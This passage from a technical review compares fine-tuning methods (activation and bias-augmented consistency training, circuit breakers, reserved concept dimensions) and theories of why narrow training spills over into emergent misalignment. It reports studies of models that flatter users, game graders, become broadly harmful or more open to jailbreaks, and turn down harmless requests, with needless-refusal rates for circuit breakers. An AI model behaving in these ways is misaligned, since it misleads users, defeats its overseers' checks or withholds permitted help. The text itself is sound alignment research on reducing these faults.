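Irpan and colleagues checked this assumption before training. They ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts and replaced its hidden representations at every layer and prompt token with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting only layer 20 gave 65%. ACT training brought the same model to 64%, well below the 86% from overwriting every layer, but the comparison is inexact because the overwriting also covered tokens that the training loss leaves out.

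### The same idea with tokens

An older method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has the same aim but uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The original model answers the clean prompt, and the developer trains the model to give that answer $y$ to the wrapped prompt. With several wrapped versions of one question, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss as

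$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{x \in X_{\text{wrapped}}} \log p(y \mid x)$$

Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods on five models. They tested for sycophancy by adding a wrong suggestion to each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They checked for lost ability by measuring accuracy on the unmodified questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Avoids sycophancy: original | ACT | BCT | MMLU accuracy: original | ACT | BCT |
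|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

On the four Gemma models, ACT and BCT end up within 2.4 points of each other on sycophancy, so their MMLU accuracy can be compared at nearly equal sycophancy. ACT does not consistently preserve accuracy better than BCT. It does worse on the two Gemma 2 models and slightly better on the two Gemma 3 models, with error margins of about one point. On Gemini, ACT lowers accuracy by 2.5 points and barely reduces sycophancy.

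Irpan and colleagues also trained models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT reduced the average jailbreak success rate from 57.5% to 38.1%, and BCT reduced it to 5.7%. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered fell from 93.8% to 88.3% with ACT and to 75.5% with BCT. ACT's smaller side effect does not show that hidden-state training is more precise, because ACT also prevented far fewer jailbreaks, and Irpan and colleagues note that milder BCT settings reduce helpfulness less.

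Gemma 2 27B offers a slightly fairer comparison because ACT worked better on it. Jailbreak success on one test set fell from 71.3% to 13.5% with ACT and to 3.5% with BCT. ACT barely changed the share of harmless requests the model answered, while BCT lowered it by two or three percentage points. That difference is well within the margin of error because each test of harmless requests had only about a hundred prompts.

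The two losses change the model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the representations of the clean and wrapped prompts move further apart, and ACT barely reduced the token loss. So a model can stop being sycophantic without its internal states on the two prompts becoming more alike.

### When the clean behaviour is already bad

Both methods copy whatever the model does on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues kept only the prompts where that behaviour was safe. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied what can happen when the model already has a fault.

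They first fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults: reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), emergent misalignment, sycophancy, or a spurious correlation that linked mentions of "ambiance" in restaurant reviews to positive ratings. They then applied one of seven consistency methods and measured the fault again. Five of the methods generate new training answers, for example by sampling several responses and keeping the one the model is most confident in. The other two are ACT and BCT, with 20 runs for each fault.

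| Fault | ACT: runs where it fell | ACT: average change | BCT: runs where it fell | BCT: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% | −55.2 points | 95% | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.2 points | 95% | −17.5 points |
| Spurious correlation | 30% | +9.5 points | 70% | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 10% | +18.8 points | 35% | +10.0 points |

ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs, the opposite of what Irpan and colleagues found. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the clean completions were often sycophantic too. The increase in sycophancy under BCT and both results for the spurious correlation could be due to chance.

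The large reductions in reward hacking and emergent misalignment may partly reflect general damage to the models. An appendix reports average MMLU scores of 0.28 after ACT and 0.26 after BCT, compared with about 0.52 for the five other methods and 0.25 for guessing. A model that scores near chance may also be too impaired to exploit a grading flaw. The extent of the damage is uncertain because the appendix's tables are hard to reconcile (another one gives Mistral 7B a score of 0.25 across methods that supposedly average 0.52). Damage could also complicate the sycophancy result, since the test uses arithmetic problems and a damaged model may be worse at spotting a user's mistake.

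### Circuit breakers and the retain term

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, push representations away from a target, whereas ACT pulls them towards one. They wanted to make a model unable to continue harmful text, whichever jailbreak had prompted it.

The method uses two datasets. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful responses, and the retain set contains text that the model should process as before. Zou and colleagues train a LoRA addition and compare the resulting hidden representations $h$ with the frozen original's $h^0$, at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B. On harmful text, the loss is

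$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0, \frac{h \cdot h^0}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h^0 \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the original vector is $(1,0)$ and the trained one is $(0.8,0.6)$, the cosine and the loss are both 0.8. If the trained vector is $(0,1)$, it is at right angles to the original and the loss is zero. Any other vector at right angles to the original also gives zero loss, so the loss does not determine what the model writes in place of the harmful text.

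On retain-set text, the loss is the distance from the original representation:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h - h^0 \rVert$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of the two terms. All the weight is on rerouting at first, then it gradually shifts until both terms are weighted equally.

Without the retain term, training could meet the rerouting target by scrambling the representations of all text. In practice, the retain set therefore determines which changes count as off-target. Training penalises changes on text like the retain set but does not directly protect text that resembles neither dataset.

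Zou and colleagues filled the retain set with ordinary instruction-following conversations and harmless requests that look dangerous. For Llama-3 they also added examples of refusals. Without the refusals, the model resisted attacks better but lost some general ability. They also trained separate models on single categories of harm, and protection spread to other categories mostly when these resembled the training category. They wanted the training to spread, but only to other harmful text, and they set that limit only through their choice of examples for the two datasets.

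Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers lowered scores on general ability benchmarks by less than 1%. But on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, the rate of needless refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral 7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. Other researchers later disputed how well circuit breakers resist attacks, so it is harder to judge whether the extra refusals were worth it.

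### Side effects on other behaviours

Benchmarks of general ability can miss large changes in behaviour. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B against one weakness at a time and tested it on four. One of their methods, MLPCT, matches the vectors inside each layer's MLP instead of the residual stream. To measure frustration, a second model scores how distressed each reply sounds, from 0 to 10, in conversations where the user keeps rejecting the model's answers. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's response, such as "Yes, absolutely". Lower scores are better on every measure.

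| Training | Sycophancy (original = 1) | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Extra compliance from prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLPCT on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

MLPCT nearly eliminated sycophancy, but it also made the model more easily frustrated and less vulnerable to prefill attacks. Token-level training also had large side effects. Training the model to stay calm raised jailbreak success from 0.49 to 0.87, possibly because the model learned to keep engaging under pressure when it should have refused. Training on jailbreaks did not reduce jailbreak success on this test, but it cut frustration from 4.50 to 0.81. General exam scores and conversation ratings barely changed in any of these models.

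The table has only one hidden-state method, trained on a different weakness from the other two, so it doesn't show which kind of loss makes trained behaviour spread more to other tasks. An experiment by Gautam and colleagues compares them more directly. They put biographical facts about a historical figure in the prompt, which can lead a model to take on that person's identity. They trained on facts about Hitler and tested on 44 figures and characters. Both BCT and MLPCT stopped the model from adopting the personas, but only MLPCT made its answers less aligned when the persona was harmless.

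Hidden-state losses also failed when the problem was in the response instead of the prompt. Gautam and colleagues tried three of them on frustration, and all three increased it, while BCT almost eliminated it. Against prefill attacks, the hidden-state losses gave almost no training signal. This is presumably because the prompt comes before the attacker's words, and a language model's representation of a token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The prompt's representations are therefore the same with and without the attack, so the loss has nothing to correct.

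### Reserving dimensions for chosen concepts

ACT and circuit breakers take their targets from the model's existing representations. Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, instead chose where in the hidden representation a concept should appear. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions in the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3-Mini as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each flag's target is a fixed positive value when the response draws on its concept, and zero otherwise.

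Training has two stages. In the first, the software writes the correct flag values into every layer, so the model can learn to use them without having to compute them. In the second, the software stops doing this and adds a penalty for wrong flags:

$$L = L_{\text{tokens}} + \lambda_t \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{16}\sum_{d \in D}\left(h_{k,d} - \hat{h}_{k,d}\right)^2$$

Here $D$ is the set of reserved dimensions, $K$ is the number of layers, and $\hat{h}_{k,d}$ is the correct value. The weight $\lambda_t$ grows during training. Ye and Cui used about 100 million tokens of synthetic text, labelled by whether each response needed knowledge of the concept. A prompt about the world's most popular pet could be labelled "dogs" even if the word never appeared.

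Ye and Cui overwrote the flags while the model responded to "Tell me a funny story", to test whether its output depended on them or only on its 3,056 other dimensions, which could represent the same concepts. With "animals" and "dogs" on, the model wrote about a dog. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. Turning on "programming" as well as "animals" and "dogs" produced a story about a dog that learned to code. These samples show that the flags can control the output, but Ye and Cui give no success rates.

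They also trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to detect each concept from the hidden representations. Average accuracy was 82.3% before training, with probes that used all 3,072 dimensions, and 71.9% afterwards, with probes that used only the unreserved dimensions. Accuracy for finance, which had no flag, fell by only 1.6 points, so the model seems to have moved some information about the chosen concepts into the flags. But probes could still detect programming with 93.2% accuracy without the flags, so switching off a flag would not necessarily remove the concept.

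Reserving 16 dimensions made the model only slightly worse at general language modelling. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 11.04 to 11.16 on Wikipedia articles. With 128 reserved dimensions, it rose to 12.22. Perplexity is a poor measure of whether the training changed unrelated behaviour, and Ye and Cui did not test for this. Such changes may be possible, because the flags also came on while the model was processing the user's words, even though the penalty covered only the assistant's.

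### A target does not determine where learning happens

Ye and Cui trained all 3.8 billion parameters, so any weight could change to help the model produce what the loss required in the reserved dimensions. Specifying 16 dimensions, or the vectors at two layers, therefore does not by itself confine learning to those places.

In the residual stream, the hidden representation after 20 layers is the initial vector plus the outputs of those layers. If a loss requires this representation to move by two units in some direction, one layer could add both units, or each of the 20 could add a tenth of a unit. All the trainable weights in these layers can receive gradient from the loss, but weights in later layers get none.

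ACT constrains the model more tightly on its training prompts than training on output tokens does, because it sets a target at every layer. But different weight changes can produce the same hidden states on those prompts and very different ones on others. Behaviour trained by ordinary fine-tuning can spread to other tasks for the same reason.

The training target can be in a different part of the model from the weights being trained. MLPCT's target is the vectors inside the MLPs, but Gautam and colleagues froze the MLP weights and trained only the attention weights. The attention updates met this target by changing the information that reached each MLP.

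Developers can separately choose which weights to train. Irpan and colleagues used ACT to train only the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers. The model avoided sycophancy 60.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% when they trained every layer, and its MMLU accuracy was 60.0% instead of 58.6%. It lost slightly less ability but also learned less, so the experiment does not show that the restriction made training more precise. Developers go further when they route a behaviour into removable parameters, because they decide in advance which weights may learn it.

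## Why training on one task changes others, and when confinement helps

Restricting which weights can learn a behaviour is worthwhile only if it changes what happens on other tasks. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, ordinary training cannot fit new examples and leave everything else unchanged, even though a large model has far more weights than a small dataset needs. The theorem also suggests what a confinement method would have to change.

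### Spillover, tangent space and overlap

Take a model with weights $\theta$ that outputs a single number $f_\theta(x)$ for each input $x$. Fine-tuning moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\hat\theta$. Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in output on inputs $z$ from some other task:

$$\text{Spill} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(f_{\hat\theta}(z) - f_{\theta_0}(z)\right)^2\right]$$

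This counts every change, good or bad, so a model that improved at the other task would also have positive spillover.

The gradient of the output on $x$, written $J_x$, is a list with one entry per weight. A small weight change $\Delta$ changes the output on $x$ by about $J_x \cdot \Delta$. With a squared loss, each step of gradient descent moves the weights along a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients. The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of all such sums, with the gradients computed at the starting weights. With 32 training examples, it has at most 32 dimensions, even if the model has billions of weights.

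Tangent-space overlap measures how much these directions matter to the other task. For each direction $v$ of length one in the tangent space, we can work out how strongly a step along $v$ would change the other task's outputs. The overlap $\gamma$ comes from the direction with the weakest effect:

$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_z\left[(J_z \cdot v)^2\right]$$

If $\gamma$ is positive, every direction available to training changes the other task's outputs to some extent.

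### The linear case

In a linear model the output is $\theta \cdot x$, so $J_x$ is $x$. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the training inputs and $r$ lists the output changes that the training examples require, fine-tuning has to find a weight change $\Delta$ with $X\Delta = r$. When there are more weights than examples, many weight changes satisfy this equation. Gradient descent finds the shortest one, $\Delta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} r$, because every step is a weighted sum of training inputs, which keeps $\Delta$ in their span.

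The output on another input $z$ changes by $z \cdot \Delta$. Since $\Delta$ lies in the tangent space, the definition of $\gamma$ gives

$$\text{Spill} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[(z \cdot \Delta)^2\right] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\gamma^2 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

The weight change also has a minimum length. If $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that $X$ can stretch any vector of length one, then $\lVert r \rVert = \lVert X\Delta \rVert \le \sigma_{\max} \lVert \Delta \rVert$. Putting the two inequalities together,

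$$\text{Spill} \ge \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r \rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

So if $\gamma$ is positive, a larger required change on the training task guarantees a larger change on the other task.

### An illustration with three weights

A made-up linear model with three weights shows how confinement affects this result. The training input is $a = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, and the other task's input is $b = (1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both tasks use the first weight, only the training task uses the second, and only the other task uses the third. Training has to change the output on $a$ by $r$.

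| Weights that training can change | Weight change $\Delta$ | Length of $\Delta$ | Change on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $(r,\,r,\,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $r$ | $r/2$ |
| First and second | $(r,\,r,\,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $r$ | $r/2$ |
| Only the second | $(0,\,\sqrt{2}\,r,\,0)$ | $1.41\,r$ | 0 |
| Only the first | $(\sqrt{2}\,r,\,0,\,0)$ | $1.41\,r$ | $r$ |

All four versions learn the training task perfectly, so their leaks can be compared directly. Training only the second weight removes the leak, while training only the first doubles it. These two versions each move a single weight by the same amount, so the difference comes entirely from which weight is trained. Confinement removes the leak only at a site that the other task does not use.

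Freezing the third weight has no effect, because training never changed it. For the same reason, freezing the parts of a model that only the other task uses would not help.

A penalty on the size of the weight change doesn't help here either, because it reduces leakage only by making the model learn less. If the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a \cdot \Delta - r)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, the best weight change is $\Delta = \frac{r}{1+\lambda}\,a$. The output then changes by $r/(1+\lambda)$ on the training task and by half that on the other task.

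### The general theorem and its assumptions

For non-linear models, Awasthi and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, with an unspecified positive constant $c$ in place of ½:

$$\text{Spill} \ge c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r \rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ refers to the matrix of training gradients instead of the training inputs. The proof assumes a squared loss and gradient descent that runs to convergence with small steps. The training gradients must be linearly independent, which requires few examples relative to the number of weights. Gradients must also change slowly as the weights move, and the required change $r$ must be small enough for the weights to stay near their starting point. The limit on $r$ depends on $\gamma$ and is lower when there is less overlap.

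The proof shows that fitting the examples requires a weight change of at least $\lVert r \rVert / (2\sigma_{\max})$. Because the gradients shift during training, part of this change falls outside the original tangent space, but that part and the error from treating the model as linear grow only with $\lVert r \rVert^2$. When $r$ is small, both are too small to cancel the spillover from the linear part. Researchers usually use small weight movement to explain why training is well behaved, but here it also guarantees spillover.

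The bound becomes weaker as the dataset grows. Each new example adds a dimension to the tangent space, which makes it more likely that some direction barely affects the other task. Since $\gamma$ depends on the direction with the smallest effect, it can be close to zero even when a typical direction has a large effect.

### Experiments on small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression, a two-layer network, and a model with one attention layer followed by a small MLP. Each input was a sequence of five 80-dimensional vectors. In one set of experiments, the inputs came from two populations, A and B, each lying close to its own six-dimensional subspace. The two subspaces had from zero to six directions in common.

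They first trained a model on 5,000 examples from both populations, with labels from a randomly initialised network. Then they shifted the labels on a few examples from A, fine-tuned on those for 50 steps, and measured how much the model's outputs on B changed. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average squared change in the linear model's outputs on B rose from 0.0026 when the subspaces shared nothing to 0.1555 when they were identical. In the attention model, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. These runs used Adam instead of plain gradient descent, so the pattern seems to extend slightly beyond the theorem's assumptions.

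They also added a penalty that pulled the attention model's weights back towards their starting values. With 100 fine-tuning examples, the weights moved much less, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

Awasthi and colleagues also tested whether spillover simply depends on how near the other task's inputs are to the training inputs. They gave populations A and B the same mean, then spread B out further and further, which moved its inputs away from A's. Spillover grew. This counts against distance alone as an explanation, but part of the result is mechanical. In a linear model, larger inputs increase the effect of any weight change, so multiplying B's variance by eight also multiplies the spillover by eight. The experiment doesn't show whether the angle between inputs matters.

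### Does the theorem apply to language models?

Nobody has yet tested the theorem on a large language model, and Awasthi and colleagues say that a more detailed study is needed to confirm their explanation for such models. The theorem assumes a squared loss, but language models are normally trained with a loss on token probabilities. Its requirement of few examples is a bigger obstacle. A language model has one output for every vocabulary entry at each response token, so with a vocabulary of 150,000, even 6,000 examples of one response token each give 900 million outputs. A rank-32 LoRA addition to a 32-billion-parameter model trains only a few hundred million numbers, so the training gradients cannot all be linearly independent. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a dataset the size of the insecure-code one, although the mechanism behind it could still operate.

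The assumption that gradients change slowly has a little more support. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes that the relative strengths of interactions between tokens stay roughly constant during fine-tuning, where an interaction's strength is how much training on one token changes the prediction of another. The earlier experiments it cites support this, but they cover only short runs of full fine-tuning on base models.

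### When an edit to hidden states would not leak

Awasthi and colleagues write about changes to weights. The extension to edits of hidden representations is an inference from their linear case, not something they prove. Suppose an intervention changes the hidden representation $h_z$ of an input $z$ to $h_z + \delta(h_z)$. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the model's output with respect to that representation. To first order, the output changes by

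$$g_z \cdot \delta(h_z)$$

This is zero if the edit is zero on the other task's inputs. It is also zero if later layers do not respond to the edit there, meaning that $g_z$ is at right angles to it.

A steering vector adds the same $v$ to every representation, so its edit is never zero. It can avoid leakage only if $v$ affects the later layers' output on the target task but not on any other task. The vectors that Bao and colleagues added to every token were far from meeting this condition, since they almost eliminated the models' ability to do arithmetic.

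LoReFT's edit can be zero on some inputs. Suppose the vectors $a$ and $b$ from the three-weight example are hidden representations, with $R = (1,0,0)$, $W = (1,1,0)$ and a bias of zero. The edit then adds the second coordinate of $h$ to the first. It changes $a$, whose second coordinate is $1/\sqrt{2}$, but not $b$, whose second coordinate is zero.

However, LoReFT's edit is a linear function of $h$ plus a constant. In a 4,096-dimensional space, if such a function is zero on 4,097 representations that don't all lie in a lower-dimensional flat subset, it is zero everywhere. LoReFT can therefore make its edit small over a wide range of other tasks, but not zero, and the token loss does not reward making it small.

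The same two factors appear when training changes a weight matrix. Let $h_x$ be the vector entering the matrix on a training input $x$, and let $g_x$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the vector leaving it. If a training step of size $s$ adds $s\,g_x h_x^\top$ to the matrix, the output on another input $z$ changes by

$$s\,(h_x \cdot h_z)(g_x \cdot g_z)$$

Training on one input affects another through this matrix only if the two inputs have similar representations when they enter it and the model uses the matrix's output in a similar way for both. This explanation leaves out interactions between tokens and between layers, but it shows why similar hidden representations might predict this effect in real models.

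### Similar prompts are more affected

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's representations before fine-tuning predict its misalignment afterwards. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured the angle between its hidden representation in the original model and the average representation of the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on a harmful dataset and had another language model score its answers from 0 to 100 for how harmful or "evil" they were.

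Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models. These correlations look stronger than they would for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. The pattern did hold across many layers.

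The effect of distance is confounded by prompt type in the medical, financial and sports datasets, where the nearby prompts tended to be open-ended and so left more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code data did not show this pattern, and distance still predicted misalignment there.

Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, in 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, fine-tuning shifted the hidden representations of training and evaluation prompts in similar directions. At the last prompt token, the shifts were more alike when the representations had overlapped more before training. Both studies measure the similarity of hidden representations, which is only one of the two factors in the formula above. Neither measures the other factor, how similarly later layers use those representations, so the results are consistent with the overlap account but don't test the theorem.

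### Narrow and general solutions

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They argue that a model trained to give bad medical advice, for example, could learn either a narrow solution, which changes only its medical answers, or a general one, which makes it broadly misaligned. The narrow solution exists, but ordinary training finds the general one because it is more efficient and more stable.

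They showed that the narrow solution exists by training a model to reach it with a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the probabilities $p$ that the fine-tuned model gives to each possible next token $k$, and the original model's probabilities $p^0$, one form is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{k} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{p^0_k}$$

This quantity is zero if the two models agree. If the original model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5, it is about 0.51. Adding a multiple of it to the training loss penalises changes in the model's outputs, whereas an ordinary weight penalty penalises changes to the weights equally in every direction.

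Soligo and colleagues then found that the general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, withstood perturbations better, and had more influence on the model's predictions for the kind of text it saw in pre-training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* summarises the efficiency result as general misalignment needing a smaller weight update. It also reports that the narrow solution is fragile, because misalignment spreads again after a little more training without the penalty.

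The difference in loss is the least informative of these measurements. Training with an extra penalty means balancing two objectives, so some increase in training loss is expected. The fragility of the narrow solution is stronger evidence because it is measured after the penalty is removed.

The three-weight example also has a narrow solution. The weight change $\frac{\sqrt{2}}{3}(r,\,2r,\,-r)$ changes the output on $a$ by exactly $r$ and leaves the output on $b$ unchanged. Its length is $1.15\,r$, compared with $r$ for the solution that leaks. Gradient descent finds the shorter one unless the loss includes a term for $b$. A preference for small updates can therefore produce leakage even in a linear model, and the two accounts are compatible on this point.

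### Penalising changes in output

The KL penalty directly discourages leakage when the developer computes it on other tasks' prompts, but computing it on the training data also discourages the model from learning the task. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests a KL penalty on the training data and compares it with LDIFS, which penalizes drift in hidden representations. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B, with one run per setting.

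| Training data | General questions: no penalty | KL | LDIFS | In-domain: no penalty | KL | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 53.0 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 26.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 22.0 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 51.3 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 17.7 |

The KL penalty cut misalignment on general questions by at least 90%, but it also cut in-domain misalignment by 31% to 62%. Without a checkpoint from the unpenalised run with the same in-domain misalignment rate, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the model learning less. The penalty also stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined operators, where accuracy was 0% or 1%, compared with 30% to 38% in ordinary training. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, none of which the original model could answer correctly.

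LDIFS, which penalises movement of the hidden representations, left both rates almost unchanged. It may be ineffective for the same reason as penalising movement of the weights, or the penalty may have been too weak to constrain the representations.

A developer can also change the direction of each training step instead of adding a penalty. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) does this with the natural gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of a matrix that measures how strongly each change would affect the model's output probabilities. This makes steps smaller in directions that would change the outputs a lot. In a model with 410 million parameters, natural-gradient LoRA changed off-target outputs 60 to 250 times less than Adam for the same gain on the target.

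The natural gradient's advantage was much smaller against a better baseline. In a 70-million-parameter model, ordinary training with a tuned KL penalty caused 1.57 times as much off-target change as the natural gradient, over a range of target gains. Both comparisons match the methods on what they learned, so they are useful evidence that the direction of an update matters separately from its size. But the models are tiny by current standards, and the off-target measure is a change in token probabilities, not in behaviour such as deception.

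### Superposition

Another explanation is superposition. A model represents far more features than its hidden representations have dimensions, which it can do by giving features directions that are not quite at right angles. As a result, changing one feature slightly changes others. For example, if two features have unit-length directions with a cosine of 0.3, moving a representation by 2 units along one raises the other by 0.6.

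Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to leakage in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*. They argue that when fine-tuning strengthens the feature behind the trained behaviour, it also strengthens harmful features with nearby directions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study measured how similar the training data, including the responses, were to a harmful direction, and found that this similarity pushes a model's answers towards harm.

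The arithmetic resembles that of the three-weight example, where the cosine between $a$ and $b$ was ½. But superposition is an overlap between features, which the model has before anyone chooses a fine-tuning method, while the theorem is about overlap between gradients, which depends on the prompts and on which weights are trainable.

### Where the accounts disagree

Changing the test prompt should matter most under the overlap account, because the spread of trained behaviour then depends on how much each prompt shares with the training data. If training simply strengthened a harmful feature everywhere, distance from the training data would matter less. Li and colleagues' correlation of −0.73 favours the overlap account. They also compared fine-tuned models with original models given a system prompt telling them to be evil. Across four models, the average correlation with distance was −0.75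 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with the evil prompt.

The accounts also differ on whether different harmful datasets produce the same internal change. Soligo and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models converged on the same linear representation of general misalignment. Under superposition, the changes could differ because each trained feature has its own neighbours, and the theorem neither implies nor rules out a shared direction.

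Li and colleagues found that misalignment directions converged only among datasets with similar formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction from its hidden representations reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. So a single general direction is unlikely to explain every case, although one may well exist for datasets that look like ordinary advice.

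The timing is harder to interpret. In the three-weight example, the leak is half of what the model has learned at every step of training, whereas misalignment appeared late in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. With many training examples, some directions take much longer to learn than others, and the directions shared with the other task could be the slow ones. A steady shift in probabilities might also go unnoticed until it was large enough to change the model's answers. Late misalignment is perhaps easier to explain if training favours the general solution because it reaches a lower loss, since that advantage would matter most near the end of training.

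None of the accounts predicts harm from the amount of change alone. The theorem gives a minimum size for the change on the other task, but a model trained on secure code could change just as much without becoming misaligned. An explanation of the harm has to involve the content of the training data, and Soligo and colleagues' account and the superposition account are both attempts at one.

These accounts imply different choices of site for confining a trained behaviour. On the overlap account, a good site is one that other tasks don't use. On the superposition account, a heavily shared layer could work, provided that the trained feature's direction there is well separated from harmful ones. If Soligo and colleagues are right, the site has to be able to express the narrow solution but not the general one. Making an intervention smaller could then worsen confinement, because the general solution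 needs a smaller change than the narrow one.

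## Do small, confined interventions leak less?

An intervention can be small because it trains few parameters, acts at few places in the model, or changes the hidden representations only slightly. These properties don't always go together. For example, a steering vector at one layer has only a few thousand parameters, but a developer can scale it up until it changes the representations a lot. The hope that small interventions leak less is mostly about the number of parameters and places.

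### ReFT compared with weight-based methods

The most direct test would be a matched comparison of ReFT and LoRA trained on the same flawed task. *ReFT*, *LOFIT* and *PreFT* all compare their methods with LoRA, but not in this way. Yin and colleagues' small test of side effects comes closest, but it measured knowledge rather than behaviour.

Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning*, tested ReFT on a vision transformer that had to learn a series of tasks without getting worse at the earlier ones. A vision transformer is an image classifier built from layers much like those of a language model. They put rank-8 LoReFT edits in all 12 layers and compared the result with full fine-tuning and three other lightweight methods, but not with LoRA.

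Luo and colleagues trained the edits on the first task only, then froze the network. For each later task, they averaged the representations of the images in each class and classified new images by comparing their representations with these averages. Because the network stays fixed, later training cannot make it forget anything. They report accuracy but no separate measure of forgetting.

The design measures something like leakage, because if training on the first few classes damages the representations of other images, accuracy on the later classes should suffer. On OmniBenchmark, final accuracy was 73.2% for the original network, 65.0% after full fine-tuning and 75.0% with ReFT. On ObjectNet, the figures were 53.6%, 48.3% and 58.6%. On ImageNet-A, however, ReFT scored 49.1%, slightly below the original network's 49.4% and full fine-tuning's 50.8%. Adapters, which are small trained modules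 added to the layers, reached 74.4% on OmniBenchmark and 55.2% on ObjectNet, so much of ReFT's advantage over full fine-tuning is not specific to editing representations.

Final accuracy also includes the classes from the first task, so these figures don't allow a matched comparison. Making the edit smaller hardly changed accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 87.6% at rank 4 and 87.1% at rank 64, and edits at one layer did about as well as edits at all twelve.

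Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect little drift. They show that ReFT's change to a representation $e$ satisfies

$$\lVert R^\top(We + b - Re) \rVert \le \lVert We + b - Re \rVert$$

when the rows of $R$ are orthonormal. But in that case the two sides are equal, so the bound only restates the size of the edit. Nothing in it keeps $W$ and $b$ small.

### Rank-1 and single-layer training

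The evidence against the claim comes mostly from emergent misalignment. A rank-1 LoRA addition is about the smallest weight change a developer can train. For a vector $z$ entering the weight matrix, it gives

$$W'z = Wz + \alpha\,(A \cdot z)\,B$$

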